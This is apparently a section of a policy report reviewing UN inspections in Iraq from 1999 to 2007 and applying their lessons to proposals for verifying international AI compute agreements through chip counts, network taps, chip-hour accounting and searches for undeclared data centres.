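Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. In early 1999, American newspapers reported two eavesdropping operations, and the evidence for one is stronger than for the other.

The better-established operation intercepted the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed the equipment and said UNSCOM had asked for it to learn how Iraq hid its weapons. According to Arms Control Today, the United States gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said the information had helped the United States choose targets for the December strikes. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, told the Boston Globe (archived by the Global Policy Forum) that the UN had controlled the operation until the United States took it over in spring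 1998 with Butler's approval. Ekéus also said the inspectors had run it during his tenure. Butler denied that UNSCOM had helped any effort to undermine Saddam Hussein.

The other operation used the camera network. In 1996 UNSCOM installed new equipment to relay pictures from distant cameras to Baghdad. On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, pointed out that this operation, unlike the radio interception, took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* repeated the Post's claims that the technicians were intelligence operatives and that at least two other Americans lent to run the camera system worked for the CIA.

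A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence to support UNSCOM but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been uninformed. Annan, Butler and Ekéus all said they had known nothing about it. The Post's account is probably right, because it was detailed and drew on government employees and documents, but the US government admitted only the radio interception.

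UNSCOM was vulnerable because it relied on governments for equipment and for almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors. From 1996 it received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, but it kept borrowing staff. Governments lent it some of the best specialists available, especially in the early years. But the people who understood the relay equipment worked for a government with its own interest in Iraqi military communications, and UNSCOM had few independent staff who could check what they installed. UNMOVIC later concluded that an inspection body must own its equipment where it can, and that other states must be able to see that it is independent.

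### The Amorim panel

In January 1999 the Security Council asked Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, to chair a panel on how to restart inspections. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was hardly neutral, but it still found a basic fault in how UNSCOM had set up monitoring. Amorim (1999) explained in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* that UNSCOM had expected to have fairly complete knowledge of Iraq's past programmes before it relied on monitoring. It had therefore kept monitoring light and left the search for old weapons to separate teams. UNSCOM kept this division of work even though Iraq's disclosures stayed incomplete.

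The panel proposed to merge the two tasks in a "reinforced" monitoring system. Inspectors would assume that Iraq knew how to misuse any relevant material it had kept or could obtain, and would investigate old questions while they monitored current activity. The more questions Iraq left open, the more intrusive monitoring would have to be. The Council could then resume monitoring without first resolving every question from the 1980s. The panel accepted that complete verification might be impossible, and left the Council to decide how much uncertainty it could tolerate.

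Inspectors would need no new legal powers, because UNSCOM had never used the full powers in its 1991 plan. The panel recommended regular visits to military sites, regional offices, better in-house laboratories, secure funding and more staff on the UN's own payroll. It also recommended that governments could give inspectors intelligence and discuss it with them to clear up uncertainties, but that inspectors should not supply any in return. None of this would get inspectors back into Iraq, and the panel admitted it had no answer to that problem.

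### Resolution 1284 and the return of inspectors

In Resolution 1284 of 17 December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and adopted much of the panel's advice. It also offered Iraq a clearer reward, stating that it intended to suspend the sanctions for renewable periods if Iraq cooperated for 120 days once reinforced monitoring was running. Russia, China and France abstained, and Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors for almost three years.

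UNMOVIC used the time to prepare. It hired its staff on UN contracts, one of several reforms that the Arms Control Association saw as meant to remove Iraq's excuses for not cooperating. It gave each inspector several weeks of training, whereas UNSCOM had given chief inspectors three days and the others none. A single office received all intelligence from governments. UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite pictures, though it still used the U-2 and Mirage flights.

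These reforms had drawbacks. Intelligence services like to hear whether their information was any good, and UNMOVIC thought its one-way rule might have discouraged some from sharing. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, objected that the new design emphasised supervising the executive chairman instead of controlling Iraq.

In September 2002, as the United States prepared for war, Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. They started work on 27 November under Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman. By 18 March 2003 they had made 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no UN inspector had visited before. They averaged more than six inspections a day, and the sites included palaces, farms and private homes. A second office, in Mosul, shortened journeys to sites in the north.

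Governments and defectors supplied many leads about underground sites and mobile germ laboratories. Inspectors used ground-penetrating radar to check for hidden rooms and found nothing significant. UNMOVIC concluded that its own inspections had produced more timely and accurate information than outside sources. This qualifies Tucker's argument that inspectors needed good intelligence to know where to go. UNSCOM had benefited greatly from suppliers' records, but by 2003 much of what governments offered was old or wrong.

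The main violation UNMOVIC confirmed was the Al Samoud 2 missile. In late 1998 UNSCOM had watched tests of an earlier version with a declared range of 149 kilometres, just under the 150-kilometre limit. In December 2002 Iraq declared that the new version had flown as far as 183 kilometres. Outside experts confirmed that the design could exceed the limit, and Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Iraq began on 1 March 2003 and had destroyed about 70 under supervision by the time the inspectors left.

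The Council had made such disputes likely by limiting missiles' range without specifying the payload, or whether the limit applied to a design, a test or a deployed weapon. UNMOVIC recommended more precise technical rules.

Blix told the Council on 7 March that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. UNMOVIC had been in Iraq for less than four months, too little time to rebuild the network of cameras and samplers that UNSCOM had installed over several years. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, and the US-led invasion began two days later.

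### What searchers found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched the country after the invasion and recovered only some old chemical munitions. Its main report, published in autumn 2004 under Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and given up its biological programme in the mid-1990s. But the group found that Iraq had worked on banned missiles, and it believed that Saddam Hussein hoped to revive other programmes once sanctions ended.

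Iraq could have resumed weapons production fairly quickly in one field, chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group judged that it could have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Nerve agents would have taken up to two years and required imported phosphorus compounds. Monitoring had given Iraq some help, because officials had met the UN's demands by building up records of where all the country's dual-use equipment was and how factories used it. They could have used these records to assemble equipment for a weapons programme.

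UNMOVIC never returned to Iraq. Security Council Report (2006) described it as doing low-key work in New York, where its staff were compiling a history of Iraq's programmes. They completed the history on 27 June 2007. Two days later, the Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate with Resolution 1762.

### UNMOVIC's lessons about the tools

According to the history, sunlight blinded some cameras, dust covered lenses, and power cuts left rooms dark. Iraqi staff often avoided using equipment that was on camera. This may have prevented misuse of that equipment, but inspectors learned little about work done elsewhere. Reviewing the recordings also took a lot of staff time. UNMOVIC found the cameras more useful at missile sites than at biological ones, as UNSCOM had expected.

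Iraq's declarations contained too much information because UNSCOM had asked for everything that might be relevant, and few inspectors ever mastered them. UNMOVIC recommended asking for less information, in precise terms, about the most important points.

UNMOVIC had more confidence in purchase records. More than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 branches of foreign banks had taken part in Iraq's weapons purchases before 1991, and Iraq could not destroy the papers they held. Old samples also proved valuable. In 1991 chemists could not properly analyse biological samples that contained disinfectant, but years later, with better methods, the same samples tested positive for Iraq's anthrax strain. UNMOVIC advised future inspectors to keep samples for 15 years.

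### Why Iraq had no stockpiles in 2003

UNMOVIC claimed that monitoring had been instrumental in stopping Iraq from resuming banned work. It noted that Iraq halted its secret missile projects of 1992 and 1993 once monitoring was fully running. It wrote that Iraq resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when inspectors were away. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis had also said in interviews that inspections deterred them. But UNMOVIC was judging its own record and its predecessor's, and it overstated the case, since Iraq imported the gyroscopes in 1995 while resident inspectors were in the country.

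Monitoring also cannot explain what happened to the old weapons, because Iraq secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 and UNSCOM's disarmament teams accounted for most of the rest. Amorim's panel credited the teams with supervising or certifying the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agent. Inspections deserve some credit even for the secret destruction, because Iraq destroyed what it feared inspectors would find. None of this explains why Iraq did not make new weapons later.

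| Period | UN presence | Missiles | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to mid-1994 | Inspections, but no full monitoring | Secret projects | Concealment of past work; no known new production |
| Mid-1994 to 1998 | Resident inspectors and instruments | Banned gyroscope imports in 1995 | Undeclared equipment; no known new production |
| 1999 to late 2002 | None | Al Samoud 2 and other banned work | No known new production |
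| Late 2002 to March 2003 | Intensive inspections | Supervised destruction of Al Samoud 2 missiles | No known new production |

The years without inspectors come closest to an experiment on what monitoring achieved. Sanctions remained in force, though Iraq was earning more from oil, and American and British aircraft kept striking its air defences. Iraq still exceeded the missile limit, which suggests that monitoring had restrained its missile work in a way that sanctions and air power alone did not. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq could lawfully build missiles with a range just under the limit, so exceeding it took only a small step.

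Iraq did not resume chemical or biological production in those years, so the presence of inspectors cannot have been its only restraint. One likely reason is that Iraq wanted sanctions lifted, and discovery would have destroyed its case in the Council. It may also have expected inspectors to return. A shortage of skilled engineers limited Iraq too. UNMOVIC found that Iraq's sarin had been only about 40 to 60 per cent pure, and that Iraq had failed to make gyroscopes after 15 years of trying. But Iraq had used impure nerve agents against Iran, so poor quality alone would not have stopped it.

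The threat of force had its clearest effect on inspectors' access. Iraq gave in to the threat in November 1998 and again in September 2002. After the United States and Britain carried it out in December 1998, the UN had no inspectors in Iraq for almost four years.

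## Applying the Iraqi system to data centres and chip factories

A data centre poses much the same problem as an Iraqi pesticide plant. Its chips can train a medical model one week and a system for attacking computer networks the next, and they look the same in both cases. Researchers who want states to agree on limits to AI propose monitoring compute, the processing power used to train and run models. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, gives two reasons for doing so. The compute used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and the large clusters of chips that supply it are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

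### What researchers propose

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al. 2026), which discusses how the United States and China might check each other's AI commitments through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. The researchers warn that these mechanisms vary in maturity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed plan for monitoring the use of thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what the state claimed, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden ones existed. The plan's six layers of evidence are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The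 researchers think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

The simplest proposals resemble UNSCOM's work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Inspectors could do this immediately if states let them in. Both sides could also watch the gates for chips entering or leaving. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also propose resident inspectors at some sites and chips that log their own activity. They would extend continuous monitoring to chip factories.

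*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes relying mainly on remote monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. UNSCOM put inspectors first, and its record supports that approach, because cameras did not find the main violations. But remote monitoring might work better for AI than it did in Iraq, because a log of what a chip has computed could hold far more information than film of a fermenter.

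### Which precedents they use

Most work on monitoring AI computing draws on the IAEA and on treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the IAEA as its model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows wording on satellite monitoring from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international arrangements, but not the Iraqi system.

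*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses Iraq as a lesson about nuclear inspections rather than about monitoring dual-use industry. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA checked the nuclear sites that Iraq declared and missed the secret ones. Governments responded by giving the agency wider powers to investigate undeclared sites in countries that accepted those powers. Baker also notes that the IAEA had exceptional authority in Iraq after the war because Iraq had been defeated.

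UNSCOM's monitoring of ordinary industry is easy to miss in a search for treaty precedents, because the Security Council imposed it, but it matches the AI problem well in one respect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons because sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of chips has many. UNSCOM's monitors spent most of their time on equipment with civilian uses, and had to judge what Iraq was doing with it. The comparison below is this report's own, but the proposed AI counterparts come from the AI papers.

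| Iraqi tool | Counterpart for AI | What carries over | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | List of sites, chips and workloads | The state commits itself to an account that inspectors can check | Full workload records would reveal trade secrets |
| Baseline | Verified count of existing chips | Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can compare sales records | Chips already in circulation may be hard to trace |
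| Tags | A unique identifier on each chip | Inspectors can check a random sample | A chip in the right place may be doing banned work |
| Cameras | Cameras aimed at the chips | Inspectors can see removal and tampering | All workloads look alike on film |
| Air samplers | Network taps and power meters | Inspectors get evidence of activity between visits | The methods of analysis are unproven |
| Import notices | Matching reports from chip seller and buyer | One side's report exposes the other's omission | A state that makes its own chips has no foreign seller |
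| Resident teams | Inspectors at data centres and fabs | They can follow up oddities and question staff repeatedly | Qualified people are scarce and expensive |
| Searches for undeclared sites | Satellites, power data, tips and short-notice visits | Large clusters need a lot of power and cooling | Many small sites can work together |

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could count chips more reliably than UNSCOM could count growth media or missile parts. Baker suggests that they pick identifiers at random from a site's declared list and ask to see those chips. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. A random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. UNSCOM needed years to find a single altered missile by sampling, but a large AI project needs thousands of chips, so a diversion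 big enough to be useful would leave many missing.

The check fails if the operator can bring chips back for the inspection or move them from room to room ahead of the inspectors. Baker would have inspectors watch the exits and require sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Inspectors would also be present when an operator scrapped old chips. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 is a good argument for that rule.

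Fabs are a natural place to start the count. The lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, is the equivalent of UNSCOM's missile "check points". The Dutch company ASML makes the type needed for the latest chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate a fab's maximum output from the number of lithography machines and the size of the building. Baker would add instruments on the production line, checks on material purchases, and monitors at the gates.

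Posting inspectors at factory gates has a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left. Chips would be harder to catch than missiles, because thousands of them fit in a truck. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border guards also can't detect chips the way they detect nuclear material, because chips give off no radiation. A chip factory could also report working chips as defective and ship them secretly, so inspectors would have to account for the rejects too.

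Monitoring fabs would also help track chips that a state made itself, which import notices would not cover. The state could omit these chips from both the fab's records and the data centre's, so inspectors at the fab would have to provide the independent record that foreign suppliers provided for Iraq.

### Finding out what the chips compute

Cameras are as limited in a data centre as they were at Iraq's fermenters. They can show inspectors that the chips are still there, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would reveal the difference if a state were determined to disguise its work.

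Network taps could provide better evidence. Training spreads a job over many chips that constantly exchange data, and a tap on the connections can record the exchange. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for agreements between rival states, combines taps with repeated computation:

1. The taps record evidence of which workloads ran, and on which hardware.
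2. The operator commits to its records before it knows which ones inspectors will check. One way to do this is to hand over a digital fingerprint of each record, which will no longer match if anyone changes the record.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample.
4. Secure computers repeat the sampled work and compare the results with the record. Several different machines do this, in case one side has compromised any of them, and their memories are then wiped.

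An operator that had already committed to its records could not "recreate" them unnoticed, as Iraq tried to do with its hospital paperwork.

Repeating the computation leaves two problems. Both countries would have to trust the computers that did it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". An operator might also design code and data to pass the check while hiding the job's real purpose. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the research still needed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, is more optimistic, concluding that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme would use purpose-built hardware on site.

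Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to restrict what chips can do without inspecting the code they run. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to anything outside it. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. UNSCOM did something similar when it refused to let Iraq rearrange chemical equipment into a layout directly usable for banned production.

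### Accounting for chip-hours

Repeating a sample of declared work does not rule out undeclared work on the same chips. To rule that out, inspectors need a material balance like the one UNSCOM drew up for growth media, but measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) instead of tonnes. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a register of what their chips do, let inspectors verify it, and then show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

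All the figures in the following example are invented. A data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors examine a period of 30 days:

- Supply: 100,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 72 million chip-hours
- Verified workloads: 50 million chip-hours
- Left to explain: 22 million chip-hours

The unexplained chip-hours equal what about 30,600 chips would supply if they ran all month. The operator says the chips were idle. Some idle time is normal, because chips break down, undergo maintenance or wait for data. But if the chips were idle for only 10 million chip-hours and spent the other 12 million secretly training a model, they would all still be in place and the cameras would show nothing unusual.

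Inspectors could detect the false claim with a power meter, as long as nobody had tampered with it. If a busy chip uses 700 watts and an idle one 100 watts, the operator's account implies consumption of 37.2 million kilowatt-hours. The true figure would be 44.4 million, or 19 per cent more.

A cleverer operator would hide the secret work by overstating how much chip time its declared jobs needed. It might finish those jobs in 38 million chip-hours, report 50 million, and use the other 12 million for the secret model. The chips would be busy for as long as the operator said, so the power reading would match. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how long the declared jobs should have taken, for instance by timing a sample on similar chips. Baker and colleagues treat estimating how efficiently a workload could run at best as an open research problem.

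Inspectors would not have to account for every chip-hour. If a banned training run needed 40 million chip-hours, 22 million unaccounted for at one site would not be enough, but two sites with gaps that size could complete the run together. Inspectors would have to add up the gaps across sites and over time, and an agreement could set the largest acceptable total in advance. UNSCOM had no such limit for growth media and was still trying to account for the unexplained amount in 1999.

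Timing matters more for AI than it did for growth media, because a state can copy a trained model and move it elsewhere, which it could not do with a factory. If inspectors finish their accounts a month after a secret training run ends, they may learn of the violation too late to contain it.

### Undeclared data centres

None of this accounting covers a data centre that inspectors do not know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of the network-tap draft, acknowledges that the proposal does not address this problem and relies on someone else to track the chips.

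Satellites can detect the heat and cooling equipment of a large site. But Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could build underground, release the heat into a lake or the sea, or put the data centre beside a power station to disguise its electricity use. Scher and Thiergart warn that a large training run might also be divided among sites with about 5,000 chips each. They therefore propose tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding the buildings.

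The Iraqi evidence supports tracking chips, since UNSCOM uncovered both the growth media and the gyroscopes by investigating purchases. Still, tracking works best for chips that inspectors have followed since manufacture, and many advanced chips are already in use. An agreement would depend more on old sales records, whistleblowers and interviews for those chips. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowing and interviews could be ready soonest, but the value of both depends on how well accomplices keep secrets.

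Inspectors would also need the right to visit a suspected site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have been reluctant to demand such visits when the suspect has a powerful ally, and they propose letting unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically. UNSCOM could choose sites itself without waiting for an accusation, and an AI inspectorate would benefit from the same freedom.

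### Trade secrets and spying

To verify the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that inspectors could also learn which sites do national-security work and how quickly a country can mobilise its compute. A state worried about revealing this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. AI could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data.

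Companies may resist inspections too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. It suggests limiting visits to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

The spying allegations in Iraq lend weight to this objection, but they also suggest remedies. Baker lists cameras without live transmission among the precautions in nuclear inspections. Inspectors who used them would lose the near-live view that UNSCOM had, but they would not need the kind of relay equipment in which American technicians reportedly hid antennas. The United States or China could also insist on examining every device before inspectors use it, and Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the network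 taps.

In addition to vetted devices, Daley asks for a system that lets the monitored state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and that separates evidence of compliance from everything else. Daley thinks it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

Staffing would be another weak point. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that could not afford such engineers might borrow experts from governments or companies, as UNSCOM did, but it would then depend on people with other loyalties.

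### Rules that go out of date

Iraq's fermenters and reaction vessels changed little during the years of monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need frequent revision. Better software lets developers train an equally capable model with less compute. In the invented example, if the banned run took 20 million chip-hours a year later instead of 40 million, it could be hidden in the gap of 22 million at one site.

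Models can also gain abilities without a new training run, for example by using more compute to work through each answer. Daley therefore treats training compute as only a temporary warning sign of what AI can do. Inspectors could keep counting chips while the limits changed, since the count does not depend on the software. But somebody must have the authority to lower the limits. The Security Council could set rules for Iraq without its consent, whereas two rival powers would have to agree on each revision.

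### Consent between powerful states

This difference in authority is the greatest weakness of the Iraqi precedent, because nobody could impose ceasefire terms like Iraq's on the United States or China. The Conversation described those terms as "not a negotiated agreement" but a condition for ending hostilities. Even under them, Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

Powerful states have nevertheless accepted intrusive monitoring when it applied to both sides. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A state that expels its rival's inspectors can expect to lose its own access in return, a consequence Iraq never faced. That prospect did not stop Russia from halting inspections under its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in August 2022. Daley thinks a monitoring agreement is plausible if both countries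 want warning of the other's progress and neither expects a brief lead to become permanent. A country that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to sign.

As of early December 2026, no state is known to have accepted international monitoring of its data centres. The United States and China have agreed on much less. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026; Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House did not define an incident, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed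 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how that will work.
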